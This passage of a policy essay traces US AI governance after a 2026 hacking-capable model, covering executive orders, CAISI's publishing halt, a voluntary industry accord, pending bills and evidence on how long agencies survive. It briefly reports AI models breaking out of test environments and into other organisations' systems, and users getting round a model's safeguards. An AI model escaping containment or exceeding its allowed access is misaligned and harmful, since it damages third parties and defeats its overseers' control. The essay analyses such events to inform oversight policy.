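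The threshold measures only hacking ability. A model that could help someone make a biological weapon but was poor at hacking would not qualify, and neither would one whose main danger was that people could not control it. The order deals closely with what Mythos had revealed but leaves out most of the dangers AI safety researchers had warned about.

The section expressly does not authorise "a mandatory governmental licensing, preclearance, or permitting requirement" for new models, so a company can refuse to take part and release its model anyway. Bernie Sanders, the independent senator from Vermont, complained that the order was voluntary and did "almost nothing to protect Americans". Adam Thierer of the R Street Institute, which favours light regulation, objected to "the continuing fiction of 'voluntarism'" and warned that officials could use such orders to gain more control over AI (both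 quoted by Lennett).

Thierer has a point about the pressure on companies. Axios reported in May that the leading laboratories were cooperating partly to avoid "more draconian steps". The administration had already declared Anthropic a supply-chain risk during their dispute over military uses. In June it also used an export control to temporarily limit foreigners' access to Anthropic's new system after the company's partners reported ways around its safeguards, according to the Wilson Center. A company that refused a voluntary test would have reason to worry about how the administration might respond. But such pressure depends on what officials want at the moment, and the public has no rule to hold them to.

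Others doubted that the government could do the work. The Brennan Center, a legal research institute, noted that the administration had cut a third of the staff at the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency, which shares responsibility for the benchmarks. The Federation of American Scientists' *Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety* (2026) objected that the NSA both sets the standard and decides which models meet it, so no outsider could catch a mistake. It suggested that independent research centres, including the Software Engineering Institute, where CERT began, serve as assessors. It also called for NIST to publish criteria for choosing trusted partners, because the order has none.

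### CAISI goes quiet

The order gave the main decisions to the NSA and left CAISI, the agency already testing models, in an uncertain position. A week after Trump signed it, the Wall Street Journal reported that officials had told CAISI to stop publishing its reviews of AI models while they implemented the order. The officials worried that advanced models could help people carry out cyberattacks or make biological weapons, according to the summary in Gizmodo's *White House Defangs AI Testing Unit at the Worst Possible Time*.

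A letter of 26 June from Sen. Budd's office (2026) is the best first-hand evidence of concern inside the president's party. Ted Budd, a North Carolina Republican, asked the White House to let CAISI publish "to the extent possible", partly because its reports had exposed security flaws in Chinese models. Budd cites the Journal as his source for the instruction, so his letter doesn't independently confirm what officials ordered.

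The halt may have been only partial at first. In an August letter to Lutnick, Ro Khanna, a California Democrat, complained specifically that CAISI had stopped publishing information on propaganda and censorship in Chinese models (Khanna, 2026). The Wilson Center's audit that month described CAISI as having "an operating evaluation function", with published assessments of three Chinese models. By November the Associated Press was reporting that CAISI had stopped publishing its research, in a story carried by ABC News (*Staff at the US center for AI safety*, 2026).

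CAISI has also lacked steady leadership. In April the administration removed the researcher Collin Burns four days after he took charge, and Khanna wrote that many people blamed the administration's hostility to Anthropic, Burns's former employer. Axios' *Scoop* (2026) reported that his successor, Chris Fall, resigned after three months. The head of NIST has since been acting director. CAISI gets only $10 million a year. FedScoop's *CAISI would benefit from more resources, OSTP director tells lawmakers* (2026) reported that Jay Obernolte, a California Republican who wants to write CAISI into law, thinks it needs close to $100 million.

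In October the White House planned to bring three senior CAISI officials under its direct supervision (Reuters' *US AI testing agency officials to move to White House* (2026)). Critics told the Associated Press that politicians might alter or suppress the centre's findings, while others hoped that being closer to the president would bring the centre more influence and money. If CAISI published its results, outsiders would have some way to judge which side was right.

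Officials finished the voluntary testing framework by its 1 August deadline. Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and Meta had not seen the details before a White House briefing three days later, according to Semafor's *White House silent on public release of its AI framework*. Forlini (2026) reported in *‘Baffling’: White House won’t publicly release AI model evaluation framework* that the White House had no plans to publish the framework, and it was still secret on 10 September, when CBS News published *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden*. There is a good case for keeping the benchmarks secret, since publishing them might help attackers or let developers train models to pass. It is harder to see why the procedures need to be secret, especially since a company can't easily decide whether to join without seeing them.

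### The autumn warnings and the accord

Over the summer OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta disclosed that their models had reached outside test environments, in some cases breaking into other organisations' systems, which made it harder to distinguish demonstrations of danger from actual harm. In September the heads of leading AI companies called for global safeguards and slower development. Zoë Baird, a former adviser to Biden's commerce secretary, argued in *A Congressional Commission on AI Risk is Overdue* (2026) that companies rarely ask for regulation or warn that their own products could be catastrophic, so their warnings should settle whether the government needs to act. She wanted Congress to appoint a commission that would report within six months.

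Trump chose a voluntary pact. On 29 September he and the leaders of Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, xAI and Nvidia signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. "Super intelligence" is Trump's new name for AI, and that day he also ordered federal agencies to use it. CAISI has since become the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence. Mascellino (2026), in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*, lists four layers of protection that the companies agreed to set up:

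- Internal controls that monitor what models can do and whether they behave as intended, including whether they hack systems without permission.
- An internal team that checks whether those controls work.
- An independent outside auditor or evaluator.
- A committee of independent directors that receives the findings and makes sure the company fixes problems.

Trump called the accord "morally binding" and praised the companies' "tremendous self-policing". The text leaves open turning these measures into law later. Vice-President JD Vance used the occasion to promote working with AI companies instead of regulating them (Robles, 2026, *White House unveils ‘super intelligence’ executive order and industry accord*). Anthropic head Dario Amodei signed but told reporters that it was only "a start" (Basu, 2026, *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*).

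In July 2023, four of the six companies had already promised Biden's White House outside testing. The new accord also covers internal audits and boards of directors, but it began without deadlines or any public plan for checking compliance. In October Trump set up a Super Intelligence Force of senior officials to work on AI policy. Gold (2026), in *White House’s AI task force gets to work*, reported that the force adopted its charter on 15 October and had 120 days to address some of the hardest questions. It first commissioned a report from the president's science advisers on cybersecurity, biological risks and control of AI models.

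The force has since given some dates. The companies agreed to form their monitoring teams, hire auditors and announce a timetable for technical safety controls by 31 December 2026. They are to have minimum internal standards for those controls by the end of January. But Stan (2026) points out in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’* that these commitments are still voluntary and that the auditors have no deadline for finishing. Each company will also hire its own auditor, so the audits will be only as independent as those contracts allow.

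### Why there are orders but no statute

In September 2026, Congress had dozens of bills to regulate the AI industry or help it grow, according to Bullis (2026), in *Congress wrestles with AI development. Here are five bills to watch*. Eleven had cleared House committees that summer, but none had reached a vote of the full House, Saxena (2026) reported in *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer*. Senate proposals included a bill requiring a "kill switch", a ban on superintelligence and a safety bill from Hawley, but none had a timetable for a vote (Stanciuc (2026), in *Sen.John Kennedy will introduce an AI kill switch bill on Wednesday*). Hawley and Blumenthal, who had run the hearing in May 2023, were still pressing their leaders for a vote, according to Solender (2026), in *AI panic sparks rare bipartisan moment on Capitol Hill*.

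Fewer people have to agree to an order or an accord than to a statute. A president can issue an order alone, and the September accord needed only six companies. A statute has to pass the House, usually win 60 votes in the Senate to end debate, and get the president's signature. But an order is also easy to stop, because only one person has to change his mind. In May, Trump's critics persuaded him overnight to cancel the ceremony.

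Orders and pledges also ask for less.

| Measure | Who agreed to it | New binding duty on AI companies |
|---|---|---|
| Pledges, July 2023 | President and seven companies | None |
| Order 14110, October 2023 | President | Report on the largest models, under a 1950 law |
| Testing agreements, May 2026 | CAISI and three companies | None for companies that did not sign |
| Order 14409, June 2026 | President | None |
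| Export control, June 2026 | Administration | Limit foreign access to Anthropic's system, under existing law |
| Accord, September 2026 | President and six companies | None |

The two measures that clearly bound companies both relied on powers Congress had granted before ChatGPT. Without such a power, a president can organise the government's work but can't force a company to delay a dangerous model. Leicht's point about advisory institutes therefore also applies to orders and pledges, which can be made quickly largely because they give opponents little to oppose.

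The comparison with 1958 is also somewhat unfair to Congress. The laws that followed Sputnik mostly gave people something, such as jobs, laboratories or student loans. A safety law for frontier models would impose costs on some of the country's most valuable companies, which many politicians believe are winning a race with China.

Disagreement over state law has been another obstacle. Many Republicans wanted federal rules mainly to replace state ones, while many Democrats would not give up state protections without strong federal rules in return. A similar dispute blocked a national ban on cloning babies. The voluntary tests may also have made a law seem less urgent, much as the FDA's claim to authority did with cloning, though there is little direct evidence that members of Congress thought this. *The Fight to Rein In AI Is Dividing Washington* (Nix, 2026) found that pressure to act had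 produced little agreement on what to do.

### Three bills in December 2026

In December there were three serious proposals for regulating frontier AI. Each would create a regulator in the Commerce Department, set up a system for evaluating advanced models and let the government block dangerous ones. *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) compares the three.

| | Revised FRONTIER Act | MONITOR Act | SAFE AI Act (discussion draft) |
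|---|---|---|---|
| Sponsors | Rep. Lori Trahan, a Democrat | Sen. Adam Schiff, a Democrat | Two House Democrats and one Republican |
| Who evaluates models | Independent organisations | Independent organisations | Government staff working inside the companies |
| Main rule | No binding federal safety standards | Approval required before release | Models must meet federal safety standards |

The SAFE AI Act, the strongest of the three, would make developers liable for unintended harm their models cause to outsiders. Under the act, CAISI could also limit how fast a company's models improve and require human oversight of that work, which Hashim and colleagues think would let it ban fully automated AI research. The MONITOR Act comes closest to the licensing agency that Altman recommended in 2023. Hashim and colleagues describe it as making the Trump administration's current approach official.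 This is surprising, since the administration's policy rules out licensing, but it suggests that they share Thierer's doubts about how voluntary the present system is.

None of the bills would override stronger state laws. This removes the dispute over the moratorium, but may also give Republicans and companies less reason to support the bills. The original FRONTIER Act, which Obernolte and members of both parties introduced in July, would have set national standards to keep rules from varying by state, according to Ripon Advance's *Obernolte, Franklin offer bipartisan bill to set national rules for advanced AI* (2026). Obernolte has not formally backed the revised version, though Trahan is still talking to him.

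The bills will lapse if the current Congress does not pass them before it ends on 3 January 2027. Their sponsors will probably have to reintroduce them in the next Congress, which Democrats will control. The SAFE AI Act would let the commerce secretary issue emergency orders to halt a model almost immediately, but most of its other measures would take 18 months to come into effect. Even if the new Congress passed the act on its first day, those measures would not apply until July 2028.

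## How long institutions outlast the attention that created them

Most of the SAFE AI Act's measures could take effect in July 2028 at the earliest, and the alarm that prompted them might be over by then. Premise 3 of the argument from Sputnik is that institutions outlast public attention. A fully durable institution survives and keeps its powers, budget and original purpose. Few of the institutions that followed Sputnik or ChatGPT have done all of this.

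### Downs's cycle

The economist Anthony Downs thought that public attention to most American social problems rose and fell in a regular pattern, which he called the issue-attention cycle. Downs (1972), in *Up and Down with Ecology*, described five stages:

1. The problem exists, and may be at its worst, but only some experts and interest groups are alarmed.
2. Dramatic events make the public notice. People are frightened but also confident that somebody can solve the problem quickly.
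3. People learn what a solution would cost, and that many of them benefit from the arrangements behind the problem, as drivers benefit from the cars that cause smog.
4. Interest declines as people become discouraged or bored, and another problem reaches the second stage.
5. The problem gets little attention, apart from occasional revivals.

Downs thought only some problems go through these stages. These problems usually hurt a minority much more than everyone else, and they arise from arrangements that benefit a majority or a powerful few. They are also not exciting in themselves, or no longer are. When television showed riots in American cities every night, people took an interest in the causes, but they lost interest once the riots stopped.

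Governments may create new agencies and programmes while attention is high. Downs wrote that these "almost always persist" and often have some effect after the public has turned to something else. His example was the Office of Economic Opportunity, founded for President Johnson's War on Poverty, which still existed in 1972. But Congress replaced it in 1975 and abolished its successor in 1981.

Pollution, the main subject of the essay, fits the claim better. In 1965 Gallup asked Americans which three of ten national problems most needed the government's attention, and 17% chose cleaner air and water. In April 1970, just after Earth Day, 53% did, according to the magazine Resources. In a different poll from January 1996, only 12% named pollution as one of their greatest concerns, while 47% named crime, according to a later article in Resources. The Environmental Protection Agency, which opened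 in 1970, was still operating in 1996.

### Bursts of activity and what they leave behind

Downs offered no statistics, but Peters and Hogwood looked for some in the official manual of the US government for their paper *In Search of the Issue-Attention Cycle* (1985). They recorded 2,071 changes to federal organisations between March 1933 and July 1982 and sorted them into three kinds: the creation of a new body, the outright termination of an old one, and "succession", in which new bodies replace an old one that dealt with a similar problem. Almost every policy area had a clear peak decade, such as the 1940s for defence and the 1970s for energy.

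In seven of twelve policy areas, the federal government reorganised most in the same decade that public concern was highest, as measured by 79 Gallup polls asking people to name the country's most important problem. In four more, it did so in the following decade. Where activity before and after a peak could be compared, it was on average 66% higher afterwards, as Downs would have expected. But the number of federal agencies grew throughout the post-war period, which would have raised the later figures anyway. Data grouped by decade also cannot show what happens in the year after a shock such as Sputnik.

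Their tables include 973 successions, which leaves about 310 terminations. Governments were about three times as likely to replace a body as to end it without a replacement. A replaced body's staff and work may continue under another name, as most of NACA's did when it became NASA.

Frank Baumgartner and Bryan Jones have a theory of why a short burst of attention can create lasting institutions. Congress and the president can deal with only a few subjects at once, so specialists handle most subjects most of the time and change policy only slightly. When a subject reaches Congress and the president, newcomers join the argument, attention attracts more attention, and the politicians may rewrite the rules. In *Essays on Policy Dynamics* (2006), Baumgartner, Jones and colleagues argue that the resulting institutions stay in place when the subject returns to the specialists, who then have to work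 within them.

Crime in the late 1960s is one example. Press coverage, congressional hearings and the share of Americans who called crime the country's most important problem rose together. Congress passed a major crime law in 1968, and federal spending on crime and justice doubled in real terms between 1969 and 1972. The three measures of attention then stopped moving together.

They also examined yearly changes in 60 categories of federal spending from 1947 to 2003. There were far more tiny changes, fewer moderate ones and more very large ones than in the rough bell curve that would be expected if budgets adjusted smoothly to events. This is good evidence that policy changes in bursts, but weaker evidence that the results of a burst will last, since Congress can also cut a budget suddenly.

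### How often agencies end

Herbert Kaufman's *Are Government Organizations Immortal?* (1976), the best-known evidence that agencies last, compared the agencies in federal departments in 1923 with those of 1973 and found that only 27 of the original group, about 15%, had disappeared. Kaufman admitted that his selection favoured survivors. Boin, Kuipers and Steenbergen (2010), in *The Life and Death of Public Organizations*, point out that many of his agencies performed core functions of the state. Lewis (2002), in *The Politics of Agency Termination*, adds that Kaufman's method missed every agency founded after 1923 and closed before 1973. A passing alarm might produce such an agency.

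David Lewis instead took 426 federal agencies founded from 1946 onwards and followed each one until it closed or until the end of 1997. By then 251 had ended. His article gives this as 62%, but 251 of 426 is 59%, the figure in The Wilson Quarterly's *Bureaucratic Deaths*. The agencies existed for a combined 6,550 years, so about 4% of those still in existence ended in a typical year. Lewis counted an agency as ended if the government abolished it along with its functions, or if its name, location and functions all changed.

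Lewis then estimated what affects an agency's risk of ending in a given year. Agencies Congress created by statute had about half the risk of those created by executive action. The risk was about 67% higher under a president from a different party than the founding president, and about twice as high when one party held both Congress and the White House. Agencies with their own line in the federal budget were not reliably safer, and neither were those that had started with more money.

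These are statistical associations, so statutes may protect agencies less than they appear to. Congress probably passes laws mainly for agencies that already have strong support, and that support may be why they last.

Boin and colleagues tested the same ideas on 63 organisations from the first years of the New Deal, President Franklin Roosevelt's response to the Great Depression. Only 16 still existed in 2007, and more than half had lasted no longer than 12 years. Those created by law had lasted 37 years on average, counting survivors at their age in 2007, compared with less than nine years for those created by executive or departmental order, though there were only eight in that group.

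Democratic presidents and Congresses, from Roosevelt's own party, were responsible for 83% of the closures. The Depression was a disaster, yet three-quarters of the organisations it produced are gone. A disaster might give AI safety stronger institutions than ChatGPT did, but they wouldn't necessarily last longer.

### Has attention to AI faded?

The best recent figures measure concern about AI, which is not quite the same as attention. Pew Research Center's *Americans have grown more concerned about AI over time* (2026) reports that 37% of American adults in 2021 and 38% in 2022 were more concerned than excited about the growing use of AI. That share jumped to 52% in 2023 and stayed between 50% and 52% through the latest survey, in June 2026. The share who were more excited than concerned halved from 18% in 2021 to 9% in 2026.

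People in other countries are similarly worried. Stanford HAI (2026), a research institute at Stanford University, cites a spring 2025 Ipsos survey of 30 countries in which 52% of adults said AI products made them nervous, up two percentage points from the year before.

The American figures look like a single rise around the time of ChatGPT with no decline afterwards. People can worry about something they seldom think about, so attention may still have fallen. But there is reason to expect AI to hold attention better than smog did, because it has only two of the three features that Downs associated with his cycle. Few people have yet suffered serious harm from AI, and powerful companies profit from it. The third feature is a lack of exciting events, and AI keeps producing them. ChatGPT was followed by GPT-4, Claude Mythos Preview and models that broke out of their test environments.

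Peters and Hogwood made a similar exception for outside events such as wars and energy crises. They observed that the Second World War could not be expected to fade as it went through the cycle. Repeated shocks may have kept AI in Downs's second stage, or restarted the cycle each time attention began to decline. Pew's figures are consistent with that, but also with the simpler explanation that people now encounter AI every day at work and school.

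Steady public concern did not protect the American institutions. President Trump revoked Biden's AI order in January 2025, and his administration renamed the US AI Safety Institute that June. Pew's measure of concern was 51% in 2024 and 50% in 2025, so an election can explain these decisions but public boredom can't. Lewis's findings about changes of party fit these events better than Downs's cycle does.

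### Four ways to decline

Abolition is the easiest kind of decline to count. Trump revoked Biden's order 448 days after Biden signed it. An institution can also lose its powers, as the NSA lost its authority over civilian computer security when Congress gave the job to a civilian agency. It can lose its budget, as most of the 1958 education programmes did when Congress stopped funding them without formally ending them. Its purpose can also change, as when the British taskforce on AI models turned from speeding up their use to studying their dangers.

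That last case shows that a change of purpose is not always bad for safety. Heavy losses do not always ruin an institution either. ARPA lost its space programme, much of its budget and its original purpose within about two years, but people now cite it as one of the great successes of the Sputnik era.

The table compares eleven of the measures that followed a shock. Its third column counts the days from the shock to the founding, excluding the day of the shock. Sputnik reached orbit on 4 October 1957, and McElroy established ARPA 126 days later, on 7 February 1958. Eisenhower signed the Space Act on day 298 and a large education act on day 333. The Bletchley summit, a two-day meeting of governments in 2023, opened 336 days after ChatGPT's release, three days more than the education act took after Sputnik.

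| Institution | Shock | Days | Legal basis | Host at founding | State in December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ARPA | Sputnik | 126 | Pentagon order | Department of Defense | Survives as DARPA, with a different purpose |
| NASA | Sputnik | 298 to the Act, 362 to opening | Statute | Independent agency | Survives |
| National Defense Education Act | Sputnik | 333 | Statute | Department of Health, Education, and Welfare | Unfunded, though parts survive in other laws |
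| Computer security directive NSDD-145 | *WarGames* | 472 | Presidential directive | Pentagon and NSA | Replaced in 1990 |
| CERT | Morris worm | 34 | Informal agreement | Software Engineering Institute | Survives, and others have copied it widely |
| Biden's Order 14110 | ChatGPT | 334 | Executive order | White House | Revoked |
| AI summits | ChatGPT | 336 | Declarations | A different government each time | Continue, with less emphasis on safety |
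| UK AI Safety Institute | ChatGPT | About 336 | Ministers' decision | Technology department | Renamed, growing and still publishing |
| US AI Safety Institute | ChatGPT | 336 | Executive decision | NIST | Renamed twice, no longer publishing its research |
| EU AI Act | ChatGPT | 610 to entry into force | EU regulation | European Commission and national authorities | Rules for models in force, most high-risk rules postponed |
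| California's SB 53 | ChatGPT | 1,034 | State statute | California | In force |

How quickly a government acted has little to do with how long the result lasted. CERT was by far the fastest to be set up and has survived for 38 years, while Biden's order took almost ten times as long to issue and was revoked after 15 months. The legal basis matters more, since a president created both measures that a later president ended outright. But ARPA and CERT both began without a statute of their own, and having a statute did not protect the education programmes' funding.

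The table can't show how often such institutions survive, because most of those listed were included for being famous. It is also too early to judge the institutions created after ChatGPT. If agencies closed at a constant 4% a year, almost nine in ten would still exist after three years. The survival of the AI institutes so far is therefore weak evidence for premise 3.

### Britain's institute and America's

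The British and American AI safety institutes are very similar. Their governments announced them in the same week of November 2023. Both test advanced models with the companies' consent, neither has its own statute, and both dropped "safety" from their names in 2025. The governing party also changed in both countries, to Labour in July 2024 and to the Republicans in January 2025.

The British institute has since grown, still publishes its test results and has the prime minister's attention. Its American counterpart has a much smaller budget, lost two directors in 2026 and, according to the Associated Press, has stopped publishing its research.

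The lack of a statute can't by itself explain the difference, because both institutes lacked one. It could still have mattered in combination with a hostile government, which can weaken an institute much more easily when no law backs it. A supportive government doesn't need a law to keep an institute.

Money is a more promising explanation because the British institute was much better funded from the start. A well-funded institute can hire good people and produce results that ministers notice. But Lewis found that bigger budgets gave agencies no clear protection, and funding may reflect how much a government wants the work done.

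Leading AI companies cooperated with both institutes, and members of Congress from both parties defended the American one. The British institute's supporters were better placed because they included prime ministers, who could fund it without persuading a separate legislature. The American institute's supporters were mostly in Congress, which has not passed a law to protect it.

Britain also changed its governing party, so a change of party is not a sufficient explanation either. Between 1989 and 2012, British ministers tended to close executive agencies that their predecessors had created, especially those much in the news, and meeting performance targets did not protect them. But AI safety had not become a party issue in Britain. Labour kept the AI safety body that the Conservatives had created, and Andy Burnham praised Rishi Sunak for founding it.

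The U.S. institute was part of a president's AI policy that his successor had promised to undo. Lewis estimates that an agency's risk of abolition roughly triples when the other party controls both the presidency and Congress. That estimate applies only loosely here, since Lewis left out research bodies and offices too small for the official manual, and the institute has not been abolished.

Partisanship explains the events of 2025 well but not those of 2026. After Mythos, the same administration first relied on the institute for new testing agreements and then reportedly told it to stop publishing. Britain's institute handles equally dangerous models and has kept publishing, so the danger of the models did not make secrecy necessary.

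The different fates are therefore most likely due to party politics, made worse by a small budget and the lack of a protective law. The administration's quarrel with Anthropic, which led to the institute losing one of its directors, was bad luck that no comparison of legal design would have predicted.

### Leicht's case for building first

Leicht argued in December 2024 that people worried about advanced AI had misused the policy window that ChatGPT opened. He thought they had spent much of their effort on binding rules for dangers that had not yet appeared, when they should have concentrated on founding, funding and protecting institutions that could advise governments once the dangers became easier to see.

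Leicht also argues that early warnings can damage campaigners' credibility. To justify strict rules early, campaigners have to describe frightening possibilities, and politicians remember these better than the caveats. If the disaster doesn't happen when expected, the next warning is less convincing. For example, the fear that AI would help people make pathogens led some officials to see the danger as more urgent than the evidence supported, and campaigners lost credibility when later research suggested that the current risk was limited.

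Early rules also invite opposition because they create paperwork and delay immediately, while their benefits come later and consist of preventing harm. Leicht expected the people who fought California's SB 1047 to be more effective the next time, because they already knew one another and had rehearsed their arguments. The bill's supporters had also acquired awkward allies, such as the actors' union, whose backing let critics portray the bill as an attempt by threatened workers to slow the technology down.

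He saw the AI safety institutes as the main success of the period because they had built up expertise that many kinds of people respected, without using up much political goodwill. He recognised that the American institute was vulnerable because Biden had tied it to a contested executive order. He also accepted that his advice would be less persuasive if AI became dangerous suddenly, with no large warning shot first, or if 2023 had been the only chance to pass strong rules.

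The next window opened in 2026, and some of what followed supports Leicht's view. The British institute could test Mythos within days because it already had the staff and the companies' trust. A letter from its directors also helped persuade Burnham to seek an international agreement, and that influence is very close to the role Leicht had imagined for such bodies. In the United States, the testing agreements of May 2026 built on the work of Biden's institute.

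But the American institute also shows that an advisory role provides little protection. Leicht wanted governments to "codify" their institutes, and Lewis's figures suggest that a statute would help. Only Congress can pass one, and it has not, even though some Republicans want to. A lasting institution may therefore require much the same legislative fight that Leicht hoped to postpone.

Binding rules have done better than Leicht expected. He listed SB 1047 as an outright failure, but its author returned with SB 53, which California's governor signed almost ten months after Leicht's essay. New York followed with its own law. Opponents of state laws were indeed well organised in 2025, but the Senate rejected the moratorium they wanted on such laws. Leicht also doubted that the EU's AI Act would have much reach, but the Commission can now inspect models and fine their developers.

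Opponents did get much of what they wanted, as his supporters could point out. SB 53 doesn't ban the release of dangerous models, and the EU has postponed most of its high-risk rules. But weak rules still bind companies, which a testing institute can't do. The failed bill may even have helped, since its veto led to the expert advice that SB 53 was based on.

The timing of the dangers is a more serious problem for Leicht's strategy. In December 2024 he listed language models capable of assisting large cyberattacks among technologies that did not yet exist. Anthropic announced Mythos 16 months later. Even if Congress had passed the SAFE AI Act that day, most of its measures would not have applied until October 2027 because of the act's 18-month delay.

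## Whether rivalry produces institutions for speed rather than safety

An institution can last for decades without making anyone safer. Premise 5 of the argument from Sputnik is that institutions created after a shock will serve safety. Sputnik fits this premise poorly, because Congress and the Pentagon mostly responded by trying to catch up with the Soviet Union. The worry about AI is that fear of China will likewise produce institutions meant for speed rather than safety.

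### From falling behind to speeding up

The worry can be stated as an argument with three premises.

1. When people see a shock as a rival's lead, they define the problem as being behind.
2. The fitting remedy for being behind is speed.
3. Safety rules cost time, so they look like a handicap.

If all three are true, such shocks will produce institutions for speed. In Kingdon's terms, how people define the problem affects which of the waiting proposals they choose. If they define it as how to catch up, they have a reason to choose a plan for a bigger laboratory but not a plan for inspections.

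*Mutually Assured Deregulation* (Abiri, 2025) uses the name "Regulation Sacrifice" for the belief that a country must give up safety oversight to win the AI race. The belief makes sense only if a lead lasts, rules slow innovation substantially, and getting ahead makes the country safer overall. Abiri thinks all three assumptions are false. The evidence against lasting leads is fairly good, since the performance gap between American and Chinese models shrank from 9% to 2% in 13 months. The evidence that rules do little to slow innovation is weaker, because much of the research Abiri cites concerns environmental regulation. But even if the belief is mistaken, rivalry can still produce institutions for speed rather than safety if politicians act on it.

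### The earlier institutions, sorted by task

| Shock | What people mainly saw | Institutions mainly for speed | Institutions mainly for safety |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sputnik | A Soviet lead | NASA, ARPA, the education act | None of the three best known |
| Fifth Generation project | A Japanese lead | MCC, the 1984 research act, Strategic Computing, Alvey, ESPRIT | None |
| *WarGames* and the Morris worm | A weakness in computers | None | The security directive, the Computer Security Act, CERT |
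| Dolly and the edited twins | A moral line crossed | California's stem cell programme | Bans and ethics committees |
| ChatGPT | A powerful new product | Britain's taskforce, at first | AI safety institutes, EU rules for models, state laws |

All eight institutions in the first two rows were mainly for speed, while the other shocks led mostly to institutions for safety. This fits the argument that rivalry produces institutions for speed, but there are only two cases of rivalry. Hardly anyone was proposing to restrain rocketry in 1957 or intelligent machines in 1981, so the new institutions might have been mainly for speed even without a rival.

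The argument also leaves out another remedy for being behind, which is to hold the rival back. In October 2022, a month before ChatGPT's release, the Biden administration restricted China's access to advanced chips, as Transformer's *How Silicon Valley sold Washington an AI race* recounts. Such controls can lengthen a lead without speeding up anyone's research.

### AlphaGo and China's plan

The investor Kai-Fu Lee, a former head of Google's Chinese business, described the victories of AlphaGo, a program that plays the board game Go, as China's Sputnik moment. AlphaGo was made by DeepMind, Google's London company. In March 2016 it beat the South Korean champion Lee Sedol by four games to one, and in May 2017 it beat Ke Jie, the top Chinese player, in all three games of a match in China. Eight weeks later the State Council, China's cabinet, published a plan to make the country the world's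 leading centre of AI innovation by 2030.

Deep Blue's chess victory was a similar shock, but the machine was American and no major American institution followed. The Chinese government responded to AlphaGo, a foreign system, with a national plan.

But the plan also had other causes. China's "Internet Plus" policy of July 2015 already included AI, and several ministries issued a three-year AI plan in May 2016, too soon after the first match for AlphaGo to have inspired much of it. The Obama White House also published a strategy for AI research that October, which gave Chinese officials another foreign example to match. AlphaGo most likely made the 2017 plan more ambitious and drew the attention of more senior officials to it.

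China's 2017 AI development plan aimed mainly to speed up AI development, but it also promised laws, ethical standards and ways to assess AI's security by 2025. China has since adopted binding rules on generative AI, so a government that wants to catch up does not always reject regulation.

One country's response to a shock can in turn shock its rival. According to Transformer, Americans began to fear losing an AI race to China after it published the plan. A defence contractor and a think tank soon compared the contest to the space race in a sponsored magazine article. In 2021 a national commission chaired by Eric Schmidt, a former head of Google, called for a fivefold increase in the Pentagon's spending on AI.

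### DeepSeek's Sputnik moment

On 20 January 2025 the Chinese company DeepSeek released R1, a model that came close to the best American ones and that anyone could download. The venture capitalist Marc Andreessen called it "AI's Sputnik moment". On 27 January the chipmaker Nvidia lost almost $600 billion in market value as investors feared that good models might need fewer chips than expected.

The Trump administration announced several AI measures around that time, but most of them had been in preparation before the alarm.

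| Measure | Date in 2025 | Planned before the alarm? |
|---|---|---|
| Revocation of Biden's AI order | 20 January | Yes, the Republican platform had promised it in July 2024 |
| Stargate, a private plan to spend up to $500 billion on data centres | 21 January | Yes, construction had already begun in Texas |
| Order to write an AI Action Plan | 23 January | Yes |
| Texas's ban on DeepSeek's app on state devices | 31 January | No |
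| Licences for selling Nvidia's H20 chip to China | April | Partly, officials had considered tighter limits under Biden |

David Sacks, then Trump's AI adviser, said DeepSeek's R1 showed Trump "was right to rescind the Biden EO" (Transformer). He was using the shock to defend a decision Trump had already made. The Action Plan, published in July, opened by declaring a race for global dominance, so DeepSeek may have influenced its tone, but Trump had ordered the plan four days before Nvidia's shares fell.

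The measures most plausibly due to DeepSeek restricted Chinese technology or China's access to American chips. The DeepSeek case is therefore weak evidence that a rival's success creates institutions for speed, although it did give people who already wanted speed a new argument.

Rivalry can also help an institution that tests the rival's products. The Action Plan asked CAISI, the American testing institute, to evaluate Chinese models, and Senator Budd later cited that work when he defended CAISI's right to publish.

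### Nuclear tests and outer space

The Cold War provides better evidence against the argument. In the spring of 1958 the physicist Hans Bethe, a member of Eisenhower's new science advisory committee, led a study of whether the United States could detect secret Soviet nuclear tests. That summer Western and Soviet-bloc experts met in Geneva to discuss the same question. Committee members James Fisk and Robert Bacher were two of the three leading American delegates.

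The experts agreed that a worldwide network of about 180 stations on land and at sea could detect most explosions above five kilotons. Negotiations on a test ban opened that October. The United States, Britain and the Soviet Union stopped testing for almost three years, and in 1963 they signed a treaty banning tests in the air, under water and in space.

Sputnik gave scientists better access to the president, but the campaign against nuclear testing began before Sputnik. In 1954, fallout from an American test fell on Marshall Islanders and the crew of a Japanese fishing boat, and one of the crew died. So Sputnik helped produce a safety measure that people wanted because testing had already harmed people.

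Sputnik had more influence on the UN's work on outer space. In December 1958 the General Assembly set up a temporary committee on the peaceful uses of space. The Soviet Union refused to take part because it thought the membership favoured the West, but a year later the Assembly set up a permanent committee, which still meets. The permanent committee helped to draft the Outer Space Treaty of 1967, which bans nuclear weapons in orbit.

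Two conditions might explain why the United States and the Soviet Union could agree on the 1963 Partial Test Ban Treaty. Fallout could reach any country, so the danger was shared, and each side could detect the other's tests by collecting air samples and recording distant shocks. The treaty left out underground tests, which were harder to tell apart from earthquakes but also released much less fallout, so the omission does not show whether the shared danger or the ability to detect tests mattered more.

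The ban on weapons in orbit suggests a third condition. Rivals may agree to give up something dangerous when neither much wants it. Neither side could easily inspect the other's satellites, but bombs in orbit offered little that ground-based missiles did not. Governments likewise found it easy to ban cloning babies when there was almost no demand for it.

### Talks between Washington and Beijing

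AI meets some of these conditions. An AI system that people could not control might endanger both countries, as might terrorists using AI. The newsletter AI Safety in China reports that, before Trump visited Beijing in May 2026, the official People's Daily called AI's safety risks a shared challenge. But both governments want AI very much, and it is harder to check than a nuclear explosion because training a model produces no seismic waves. Perry World House's *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security* (2025), a collection of expert papers, concludes that traditional arms control is ill-suited to AGI.

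Official US-China talks in Geneva in 2024 achieved little. According to the Carnegie Endowment (2026), the Americans sent technical experts to discuss extreme risks, while the Chinese sent foreign policy experts who hoped to get export controls lifted.

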